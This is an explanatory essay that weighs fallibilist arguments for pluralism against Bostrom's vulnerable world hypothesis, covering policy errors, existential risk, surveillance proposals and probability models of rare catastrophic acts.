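# The vulnerable world hypothesis and the case for pluralism as a means of correcting errors

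## How is a society of rivals supposed to correct its errors?

Fallibilism is the view that any belief, policy or institution may be mistaken, so none should be exempt from criticism. The philosopher Karl Popper based a theory of politics on this view, and the physicist David Deutsch has developed it further. They argue that people will always make mistakes, and that a society improves by keeping rivals and critics who can expose its mistakes and undo them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. If he is right, one reckless or malicious actor among many rivals could end the process of correction for everyone.

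Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban of 2021 shows how correction of an ordinary policy error tends to go. That spring, the president banned imports of chemical fertiliser and committed the country's farmers to organic methods overnight. Sri Lanka imported more than 95% of its fertiliser and had little to replace it with. Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes (2026), in *When an entire country loses access to fertiliser*, estimate that rice yields fell by about 25% and that the average welfare loss was equivalent to a 7.3% drop in income, with farmers losing almost 20%. The ban was meant to save foreign exchange, but it cut agricultural exports by $596 million. The government reversed the policy in November.

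The government resisted criticism before it reversed the policy. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Overnight conversion to 'exclusively organic agriculture' in Sri Lanka*, the agriculture faculty at the University of Peradeniya had advised the government to phase in organic farming area by area. The president and his ministers accused such critics of working for a "fertiliser mafia". Most agricultural officials kept quiet, some for fear of losing their posts. Then the crops yellowed, farmers protested across the country, and Sri Lanka had to import 650,000 tons of rice in six months, about 27% of a year's needs. The president at first blamed poor implementation. In spring 2022, with the economy collapsing and crowds in the streets, he admitted that the policy had been a mistake. The correction came late and after serious harm, but Sri Lanka still had farmers who protested, agronomists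 with a better plan, and foreign suppliers of rice and fertiliser.

Creating mirror bacteria might be a mistake that no society could correct. These hypothetical microbes would have molecules with the opposite handedness to those of all known life, and the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to stop them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had spent years working toward the technology, warned against building it. Members of the group estimated in Think Global Health that someone could do so within 10 to 30 years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, described the possible harm as "broad, irreversible, and concurrent". The scientists wrote in their technical report, in a passage reprinted by The Debrief, that releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria had "little realistic prospect" of averting the damage. It is uncertain whether mirror bacteria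 would kill everyone, but if they did, nobody would be left to protest, to send supplies from abroad or to reverse the decision the next season.

### Why fallibilists want critics

Popper took his model from science, where people guess at an explanation, look for ways in which it fails, and drop it when they find a better one. He thought all knowledge, including knowledge of society, was conjectural in this way, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. Deutsch argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that guesses need checking because there are always many more ways of being wrong than of being right, so most guesses are wrong at first. If so, finding wiser decision-makers matters less than how soon somebody notices a bad guess and whether that person can do anything about it, because wise people guess too.

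Deutsch notes that people had the mental equipment to innovate for hundreds of thousands of years, yet made almost no progress. He infers that their cultures must have suppressed new ideas, training children so thoroughly to conform that as adults they could hardly conceive of improvement. This inference is speculative. The science writer Matt Ridley stresses population as a driver of progress, and small, scattered groups might have stagnated without much oppression. Deutsch answers that population has never been the biggest factor, and points to ancient Athens, which outpaced the rest of the world at the time.

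He also calls the open society the only stable kind, though in his own account of prehistory closed cultures lasted for thousands of centuries. He seems to mean that only an open society stays stable when unforeseen problems arise, because people drilled in obedience are bad at solving them. Even so, if his account of prehistory is right, a society can survive for a very long time without correcting its errors.

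### Getting rid of bad rulers

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper complained that political philosophers from Plato to Marx had asked the wrong question, namely who should rule. Their answers included the best, the workers and the people. He wanted them to ask instead how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, a question he restated in *From the archives*, an essay for *The Economist* (Popper, 1988). An open society, in his sense, is one whose members can peacefully criticise and replace their rulers and policies.

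With the question changed, Popper need not claim that voters are wise. He says that majorities may be wrong even on the most important matters, and he notes that the Athenians knew a popular vote could give a leader the powers of a tyrant. He claims only that people who could never have designed a policy can still judge it once they have lived under it, and that elections regularly let them do so. The losing party then has a motive to work out what it got wrong. For this reason Popper preferred two large parties to proportional representation. In a coalition, each partner can blame the others, so voters cannot tell whom to punish.

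Popper also wanted institutions that balance the rulers' power against other powers, to limit the harm a bad government can do before voters remove it. But dividing power makes it harder to tell who is to blame, so a constitution that makes blame clear has to concentrate power. Deutsch told Dwarkesh Patel, in the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, that American checks and balances leave nobody to blame for anything, and that no country fully meets Popper's standard, though Britain comes closest. Popper wanted both limited power and clear blame, but gave little attention to how to design institutions that would provide them.

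Project Syndicate's *Democracy without democrats* describes a harder case, in which voters replace a government that accepts democracy with one that does not. Popper's reply is that no majority, however large, should have the right to abandon the rule of law. But people and institutions must be strong enough to enforce that principle. Otherwise, voters can peacefully elect rulers whom they cannot later vote out.

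### Reform in small steps

Popper applied the same thinking to policy. He contrasted "utopian" engineering, which rebuilds society from a blueprint, with "piecemeal" engineering, which changes one institution at a time and aims at urgent evils such as unemployment. In the chapter *We can work it out*, Alexander (2024), a philosopher critical of Popper's conclusion, lists Popper's examples of suitable targets: health insurance, arbitration courts, and educational reform.

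Small steps have two advantages for a fallibilist. If a government changes one institution at a time, people have a fair chance of tracing any harm to its cause, which they don't have if it changes twenty at once. And a failed reform of one institution leaves the others standing, so the government can undo it. Popper also objected that grand plans need concentrated power. Rebuilding a society takes decades and upsets many people, so the planners end up silencing complaints that contain the information they need. Alexander gives a comic example from the Soviet Union. Planners there judged factories by how much raw material they used, so factories made heavier and heavier chandeliers. Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1957 that the chandeliers were so heavy they might pull down the ceilings.

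Alexander accepts that nobody knows enough to redesign a whole society, but he objects that Popper left out the middle ground between doing that and solving problems one at a time. Many social problems are intertwined, so solving one worsens or eases another, and a reformer who tackles them separately may get stuck. Alexander borrows a picture from evolutionary biology, in which the possible arrangements of a society form a landscape and the better ones lie higher. Someone who only takes small steps uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if there is a mountain across the valley. To reach the mountain, a society must change several things together and perhaps get worse for a while.

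Sri Lanka suggests another limit, which is that small trials may not predict what happens nationwide. The president's 2019 election manifesto had promised a gradual shift to organic farming within ten years. Some of his supporters ran organic farms of less than a hectare and reported good results, but those results could not show what would happen when every farm in the country needed compost in the same season. Small trials can also mislead in the opposite direction. Ghose and colleagues find that field experiments with a few hundred farmers overstate the yield losses from a national fertiliser shortage by 20–50%, because in a national shortage farm wages fall and crop prices rise, and both changes reduce the loss.

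A small trial can give the wrong answer about a large policy. But it seems beyond dispute that keeping a trial small limits the harm a wrong answer can do, and this seems a stronger argument for Popper's piecemeal reform than the accuracy of the lessons.

### Rival parties and rival states

Pluralism, the existence of many independent centres of decision, comes in two kinds, which help correct errors in different ways. Within a state, these centres include opposition parties, newspapers, universities, courts, firms and farmers' unions. They criticise the government in detail because they live with its policies, and in a democracy they can supply a replacement.

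Independent states help most to correct errors when a government has silenced its critics at home. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) lists what can happen to a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Other states may overtake it, invade it or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate. Technology and science may filter in from abroad, and the sight of better-run countries may inspire reform or revolution. People can also compare results when one government tries a policy and its neighbours do not, which they could hardly do if all had adopted it together.

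Rivalry between parties corrects errors more peacefully than rivalry between states, because parties share a law that sets when the loser must leave office. States have no such arrangement, and one of the remedies on Bostrom's list is invasion. Popper's argument is also about how to constitute a state, and does not by itself show that the world needs many states. Someone could accept it fully and still favour an elected world government. The case for keeping many states has to rest on something else, chiefly the help that outsiders can give once a country's own means of correction have failed.

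### What a singleton is

Bostrom calls the alternative a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

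The definition of a singleton is much wider than the tyranny the word suggests. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. Its inhabitants might pursue quite different goals and elect the people who decide its policy. It might also be a narrow authority that guarantees security and otherwise leaves people alone.

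A singleton is attractive because it can solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, above all dangerous arms races. But Bostrom acknowledges that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it, whereas the failure of one state leaves the others in place. Competition, emigration and the example of other countries would no longer help. A good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies within itself to reduce this risk, but that variety would depend on the singleton's continued goodwill, while independent states can differ without permission. An elected singleton would therefore keep the first kind of pluralism but lose the second.

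### Errors that nobody can correct

All these methods of correction depend on trial and error, which works only if someone, not necessarily whoever made the error, survives to learn from it. If a state destroys itself, other states may still learn from its ruin.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. A recession is endurable, while genocide is terminal for the people who suffer it, though other peoples survive. He argued that trial and error fails when a danger is both global and terminal, because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people must rely on foresight and preventive action.

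A terminal error is a mistake that leaves nobody able to correct it. Extinction is the clearest example. Bostrom suggests it could be caused by an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before symptoms appear and then kills most of those it infects. He cites Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

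Permanent misrule fits the definition too. People survive and may know what has gone wrong, but they cannot change it. Bostrom classes a decade-long worldwide Nazi-style Reich as horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. The same regime would be terminal if it never ended. In his paper on singletons, he suggests that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might make a singleton "perpetually stable" by letting it stop every internal challenge before it grew. The historical evidence is mixed on whether any government could hold on so completely.

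Bostrom's category of existential risk covers both outcomes, since it includes anything that would annihilate Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He asks how much potential is lost, which is slightly different from asking whether anyone can still correct the mistake. A comfortable but unalterable regime might preserve enough potential to fall outside his category, yet leave no one able to correct its mistakes. A fallibilist would still object to it, because its founders will have made mistakes they could not see.

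Fallibilists can correct some errors without having to survive them first, because people can criticise a plan before anyone carries it out. Scientists warned against mirror bacteria at least a decade before anyone could build them. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford et al., 2026) likewise puts prevention first and treats countermeasures as a limited fallback. But foresight is also guesswork. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but if they had wrongly calculated that the test was safe, nobody would have survived to correct the mistake. Even a sound warning protects people only if every laboratory able to build the technology heeds it.

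## What does the vulnerable world hypothesis claim?

Mirror bacteria would be hard to make, and scientists had years to warn against them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers inventions that might arrive without warning and be easy to use. He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, because he sees no sign that people have been especially careful about what they invent.

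Bostrom uses "technology" broadly to include ideologies, scientific ideas and ways of organising people as well as machines, so a black ball need not be a weapon. He admits that the urn is a crude picture. Researchers often have some idea of what an invention will do before they finish it, so he suggests imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour.

### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed useful atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very difficult to produce. This is a large part of why only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion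 by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If he got President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside government laboratories, the physicists put out of work would try to guess the reason, and some would guess right. One might show off by telling a friend, and another might publish on principle. Scientists abroad would also make the discovery themselves.

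After the first few cities were destroyed, governments would try to confiscate glass and batteries. They would need informers, constant police raids and perhaps on-the-spot execution of anyone caught with the materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic version, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build another bomb. The survivors' descendants would face the same danger as soon as they relearned how to make sheet glass and generate electricity.

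After the first explosion in this story, everyone recognizes the mistake, and nearly everyone wants to prevent more explosions. They fail because every person with a battery and a pane of glass would have to refrain from causing one.

### The hypothesis and its threshold

Bostrom proposes that if technological development continues, people will at some unspecified point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has by then moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

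The semi-anarchic default condition is his description of the present world order, and it has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act. Every state forbids murder, for example, and murders still happen.
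- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve problems that need all states to cooperate, least of all when states think their vital security is at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. That death toll would be about 1.2 billion people today. As a share of humanity, it is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. The economic threshold is also far beyond anything on record. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

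This would be terrible, but some 85% of humanity could survive it, probably including many people able to work out what had caused it. So the hypothesis could be true even if nobody ever made a terminal error. Bostrom deliberately set the threshold low because he wanted to know when the present order becomes dangerous enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change. He thinks most people would accept much more surveillance to prevent even the occasional destruction of a whole region. He also defines a stronger version, in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe, but he mostly discusses the weaker one. Showing that a world of rivals will leave nobody to correct its mistakes requires something closer to the stronger version.

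The two versions may be closer than they look, though. In the easy nukes story, survivors of the first disaster still know how to make the bomb, so the danger remains. The world might not recover from a series of such disasters, even if it could recover from one.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types, with slightly odd numbering.

Easy nukes is Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can bring civilization down. The level of ease that makes the world vulnerable depends on how much harm a single use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If the same five people could instead make a germ in that year that would kill billions after one release, he thinks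 civilization would probably last only a few years. Even if each attack destroyed only one city, hundreds of attackers acting separately could devastate civilization. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

Type-2a vulnerabilities come from powerful actors with ordinary motives. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". Many strategists think that nuclear deterrence became stable in the mid-1960s, once both superpowers could expect to hit back after a surprise attack, and they credit much of this to missile submarines that were very hard to find. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Each side could then have expected to come through fairly unscathed if it fired first, and each would have had reason to fear that the other was about to fire. He sees a possible real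 case in the race to build superintelligent machines, where a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little damage, and the total is devastating. The example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is. Emissions now expected to warm the world by about 3°C would instead warm it by 15 or 20°C. No single driver or factory owner could cause the disaster, but each would still gain by continuing to emit.

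Type-0 covers accidents caused by honest mistakes. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. His main example of Type-0 is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment starts a process that turns ordinary matter into an exotic form and destroys the planet. Physicists put the chance of this at practically zero, but their analysis might contain a flaw that nobody has spotted.

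The types call for different remedies.

| Example | Would preventive policing help? | Would global governance help? |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes (Type-1) | Yes, it is the main remedy | Yes, where some states refuse to police their own people |
| Safe first strike (Type-2a) | Not clearly, and it might make war between states worse | Yes, it is the main remedy |
| Worse global warming (Type-2b) | Ordinary enforcement after the fact would do | Yes, to stop states leaving the costs to others |
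| Surprising strangelets (Type-0) | Not clearly | Only if it made people more cautious |

A germ that a single person could use to kill billions would require both remedies. Every state would have to monitor its people closely, and something would have to compel the states that declined. Bostrom compares a country that refused because its constitution protects privacy, even if it were otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates. Here his argument conflicts directly with the case for keeping many independent states, because no country would be able to refuse and show the others that doing so was safe.

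Surprising strangelets fits poorly with the other three types of vulnerability. By definition, it is a disaster that even well-coordinated people would cause by misjudging the risks. A world authority could make the same mistake. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that leaders with great surveillance powers might be more or less prone to such foolish decisions. Of the four types, this one is closest to what worries a fallibilist, and stronger control protects least against it.

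### Why not stop inventing, or change people?

Bostrom sees four ways, in principle, to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, policing individuals extremely effectively, and establishing effective global governance. He expects little from the first two.

Bostrom defines technology so broadly that halting it would mean halting nearly all inventive work everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers selective restraint, such as discouraging research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power could hardly make up for cheaper bomb material. More generally, he favours differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection arrives first.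 Even if everything will eventually be invented, a month's delay could matter while others are still working on a defence. But the benefit is temporary, and the danger returns if attack keeps its advantage over defence however far technology advances.

Changing people's motives would do little against easy nukes. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the next black ball would be. It might let an average person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone alive, and he treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers then saves civilization only if the original number could destroy it with the technology but half of them could not. For that to be true, the technology's destructive power must fall within a particular factor of two, in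 a range that runs from a million deaths to more than eight billion, or nearly four powers of ten. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two is about 7.5% of four powers of ten, which is in line with his estimate.

He makes a similar argument about greed for the scenario of worse global warming. He imagines an act that saves each person who does it some share of their annual income, but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He guesses that a saving of under 1% would tempt half the world. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2%, this would prevent disaster only if the saving was between 1% and 2%. He is more hopeful about safe first strikes, because only a few governments would have to change. Two nuclear powers with a relationship like that of Finland and Sweden would have much less to fear from each other.

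Other familiar measures also leave gaps. Censorship cannot stop other people from making the same discovery, and controls on materials are useless when the ingredients are already in every house. The threat of punishment does not deter people who do not mind being caught. Bostrom still recommends several partial measures for biotechnology, such as checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that not everyone can buy a machine that does it. He says it might be prudent to begin with steps like these. But each protects against particular black balls, and he wants something that would work against most of them, including ones that nobody has thought of. He thinks only far stronger policing and global governance could do that.

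### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If the software detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" looks at the feed. The officer can talk to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, such as in most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

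Bostrom calculates that if this system cost about $140 per person per year, the whole world could live under it for less than 1% of world GDP. That comes to about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. The $140 is an assumption about how far prices might fall, and he does not break it down into cameras, data storage, officers and drones. He thinks that at this price the system would probably pay for itself through lower spending on police, courts and prisons. He grants that whether it would catch the right people depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether anyone can tell them apart from innocent activity.

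He can imagine societies drifting into such a system because each step is convenient, or adopting it in a hurry after a shock. He expects that if a few major cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

In the safe first strike case, global governance could mean a world authority that orders all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and sends inspectors to make sure nobody rebuilds them. Or the authority could keep its own arsenal to deal with anyone who tries. Bostrom notes that, for the hypothesis, a single superpower would also count as global governance if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. This is a much lower standard than an elected world government, and it doesn't ensure that anyone could remove the rulers.

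Bostrom argues that the police would need to suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and that the world authority would need to settle only disputes that could end in devastation. But a camera around everyone's neck would record much more than preparations for such acts, so these limits would hold only if the people in charge kept to them.

### Building the system before anyone needs it

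Bostrom doubts that waiting to act until a black ball comes into view would work. During the Cold War, both sides knew that they might annihilate each other, and getting rid of most of their nuclear weapons would have greatly reduced the risk. Yet they achieved only limited disarmament in several decades, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms. He acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was a success. But states generally take a long time to see why they need an agreement, negotiate it and set up the institutions to carry it out, and by the time the last country agrees, another may have changed its mind.

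There may be even less time to respond when the threat comes from individuals. A leading laboratory might publish a paper, and a week later a blogger looking for readers might explain how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. Bostrom thinks that in a bad case governments would have hours or days to respond, while a reliable Panopticon would take many years to build. So he raises the possibility of building it in advance and keeping most of it on standby.

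He calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it would be a risk even if nobody intended to use it for totalitarian rule. Designers could reduce the risk by requiring several independent parties to consent before the system would run, and by giving each official only the information they need. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. Even if the system still made totalitarianism more likely on balance, he thinks the protection might be worth the added risk.

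The argument about timing gives a government that thinks the hypothesis fairly likely a reason to start building the preventive system now, before any black ball appears. Without that argument, the government could wait to act until one did. This is awkward for a fallibilist, because it would be hard to judge the policy by its results. If no catastrophe came, supporters would say the system had prevented one, and critics would say there had never been any danger.

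### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the world is vulnerable, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. He offers the hypothesis as one reason among others for stronger policing and global governance, and he takes the strength of that reason to be roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not say whether this reason outweighs the reasons against such measures.

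Bostrom lists some of those reasons himself. Surveillance could help despots put down rebellions, or let an intolerant majority hound people with unpopular beliefs. People who thought everything they said was recorded might become timid and conventional. And if a bad enough ideology or interest group captured a world government, he warns, the regime "might never allow experiments with alternatives" that could reveal a better way. This is close to Popper's complaint about planners who silence the people best placed to tell them what is going wrong. But Bostrom discusses these dangers only briefly, on the grounds that they are already well known.

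Some critics treat the paper as a case for worldwide surveillance. Defenders reply that these critics ignore the argument's condition, which is that the hypothesis is true, and that Bostrom discusses the dangers of surveillance openly. The critics answer that he published in a policy journal, listed policy implications at the top, and gave the dangers only a few sentences, so people in power may remember the proposal without its condition.

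The defenders are right about the wording. Bostrom introduced the idea to a TED audience, in a conversation transcribed by the subtitling site Amara, as a way of thinking about a structural feature of the human condition. That doesn't sound like a programme for government. Yet the critics have reason to worry about how people will use the paper. Bostrom ends it by advising anyone able to influence policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes there may be the only general protection. His argument about timing also favours acting on a probability, so the "if" restrains a worried government less than the defenders suggest.

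He answered the charge in a later interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, which appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*. He said he chose the name "freedom tag" to emphasise its Orwellian character. His gut sympathies lie with individuals who defy the state, but he described himself as closer to agnostic on whether more surveillance would make the future better or worse. He could imagine a pleasant version, like a village where everybody knows how everybody else behaves and a cheat cannot simply move on to the next victim. He also thought that existing AI could go through what everyone says and writes and work out what they think of the government, a job that used to take a human analyst for each suspect.

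In the same interview he guessed that a black ball, if there is one, would most likely come from AI at an intermediate level, short of superintelligence. Such AI might help someone design a biological weapon. Automated propaganda or surveillance might also dangerously destabilize society. He told Greenberg that AI differs from most other threats because, if its development goes well, it could protect people against many of the others.

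Bostrom's most recent statement is in Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026). Asked whether people already live in a vulnerable world, he replied that AI and biotechnology are "still at least a little bit off" from a stage at which civilization could be destroyed. He was less sure about information systems, since social media might be pushing public debate towards something insane or violent without anyone noticing until late in the process. The AI risks he listed included its use to create weapons of mass destruction and to run totalitarian regimes. He favoured more cooperation between the major powers, but his example was far more modest than a world authority. He suggested that Chinese investors could buy shares in American AI companies and Americans in Chinese ones, so that each side would gain something if the other succeeded.

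## Why could one defector among many be enough?

When thousands or millions of people can each do irreparable harm, even a very trustworthy population becomes dangerous if it is large enough. Nobody can bargain on behalf of so many people, whereas a bargain between China and the United States has to satisfy only two governments. Those governments might fear each other less, for example, if Chinese and American investors owned shares in each other's AI companies.

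### Small chances, many people

Suppose that n people are each able to commit a fatal act, one that would destroy civilization by itself. In any year each of them has the same small chance, p, of committing it, whatever the others do. The chance that one particular person refrains is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them refrain is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. So the chance that at least one of them acts is:

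1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows the result when p is one in a million, and again when p is half that.

| People able to commit the act | Yearly chance of catastrophe if p is one in a million | If p is one in two million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 63% | 39% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 99.3% |
| 8 billion | practically 100% | practically 100% |

With a million people, the average is one fatal act a year, but the chance of at least one in a given year is 63% rather than 100% because the acts would not be evenly spaced. Some years would have two or three, and about 37% would have none.

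Halving p would be a great achievement, since everyone in the group, including the angriest and most deluded, would have to become half as likely to do the worst they could. This would halve the yearly risk in a group of 10,000 people, but the risk would hardly change in a group of ten million, because several people would probably still act within the year. Halving p doubles the expected wait before the first fatal act, however many people there are. For 10,000 people the wait grows from about 100 years to 200, but for eight billion it grows from about one hour to two.

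Even the 1% annual risk in the top row grows to 63% over a century, because 10,000 people have as many chances to act in that time as a million people have in one year. To keep the risk below 1% per century with eight billion capable people, p would have to be about one in 80 trillion.

The total risk therefore depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability opens when someone discovers the destructive technique and closes when protection becomes affordable. If 10,000 people had the technique and a defence arrived after ten years, halving p would cut the total risk from 9.5% to 4.9%. With a million people, civilization would almost certainly be destroyed before the defence arrived, even if p were halved.

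### How long would such a civilization last?

The physician John Sotos used the same reasoning to model the lifetime of civilizations whose members hold a biotechnology that could end them. His model has two parameters, which are n and p in the notation above. The first reflects how many people the technology gives this power, and the second is a psychological and social measure of how likely each is to use it. The chance that a civilization survives for t years is (1 − p)ⁿᵗ. The average lifetime is slightly below 1/(np), and the median, by which time half of such civilizations would have ended, is about 0.69/(np).

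Sotos estimated the biotechnology parameter using data from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. He found that humanity's median survival time would be between decades and centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology. If 100,000 people had the technology, the median would be 30 years if each had a yearly chance of about one in 4 million of using it, and 300 years if the chance was about one in 43 million.

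He offered the model as a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of other civilizations in so large a universe. Half of all civilizations would remain after one median lifetime, a quarter after two, and about one in 10²⁴ after eighty. If they all develop advanced biotechnology before spreading among the stars, hardly any would survive long enough to be noticed. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) had already proposed this explanation. It argues that any species with computers good enough for building rockets will almost immediately use them to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a germ that kills everyone.

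The equation is sound, but the forecast depends on its inputs. Publishing biology papers doesn't show that someone could make a civilization-ending germ, and there is no record of how often people who could make one would do so. The model also keeps n and p constant. If a civilization kept improving its vaccines or restricting the most dangerous techniques, its hazard rate (the chance of catastrophe in a given period, if none has happened before) would fall, and it could last much longer than the model predicts. If the techniques kept getting easier, it would do worse than predicted.

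### When nobody knows how many attackers it takes

The formula assumes one act is enough. Bostrom's estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10% also covers technologies that require many attackers. The estimate depends on the probability of each number of attackers that might be required.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying technology whatever the penalty. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If all of them would attack, halving their number through education or psychiatric care would add protection only against technologies that need between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers to destroy civilization.

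Bostrom assumes that the number of attackers required is equally likely to fall in each power of ten (a uniform prior in log space). This seems more reasonable than treating every number as equally likely when people have no idea of even the number's rough size. The range from 1 to 8,000 covers 3.9 powers of ten, and a doubling covers only 0.3, so halving the attackers removes about 8% of the risk. It would remove half if every number in the range were equally likely. Under Bostrom's assumption, the reduction is 10% if the residual is a thousand people and 5% if it is a million.

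This argument rests on our not knowing how many attackers a black ball would take, so better knowledge could overturn it. If biologists learned that the most likely black ball would take about 5,000 attackers, cutting the number of attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 would be extremely valuable. The argument also leaves out time. Half as many attackers would usually do their damage more slowly, and survivors of the first attacks might use the delay to build a defence.

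### When everyone means well

People may also commit the fatal act by accident. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) gives an example in which 500 people out of ten billion have access to a "doomsday button". If each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by mistake, civilization has a 99% chance of collapsing within the decade.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a less obvious danger, in which people act deliberately and for the common good. In its example, each of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and releases the particles, which cools the whole world.

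Each country in this story makes an honest estimate that may be too high or too low. The average of the twenty estimates might be close to the truth, but the most optimistic country decides the outcome, and the more countries there are, the larger its error is likely to be. Economists know a similar problem from auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who has most overestimated the prize's value.

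Bostrom and his co-authors use a simple model to show how strong the effect is. Suppose that a harmful project has a true value of −1, and that several countries each estimate its value. No country is selfish or biased towards action, but each estimate misses the truth by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. A country goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero. A single country would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one country does so is about 50% with four countries, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty.

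In Australia, for example, many landowners could have introduced wild rabbits, but it took only one. In 1859, Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly thinking that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

A much worse project is harder to mistake for a good one. If its true value is −3 and the errors are the same size, each country has only about a 0.13% chance of approving it, and the risk that at least one of twenty countries does so falls to under 3%. But if a thousand laboratories could carry it out, the risk would be 74%. Errors may also be larger than people think. The yield of the Castle Bravo bomb was almost double the top of the range its scientists had calculated.

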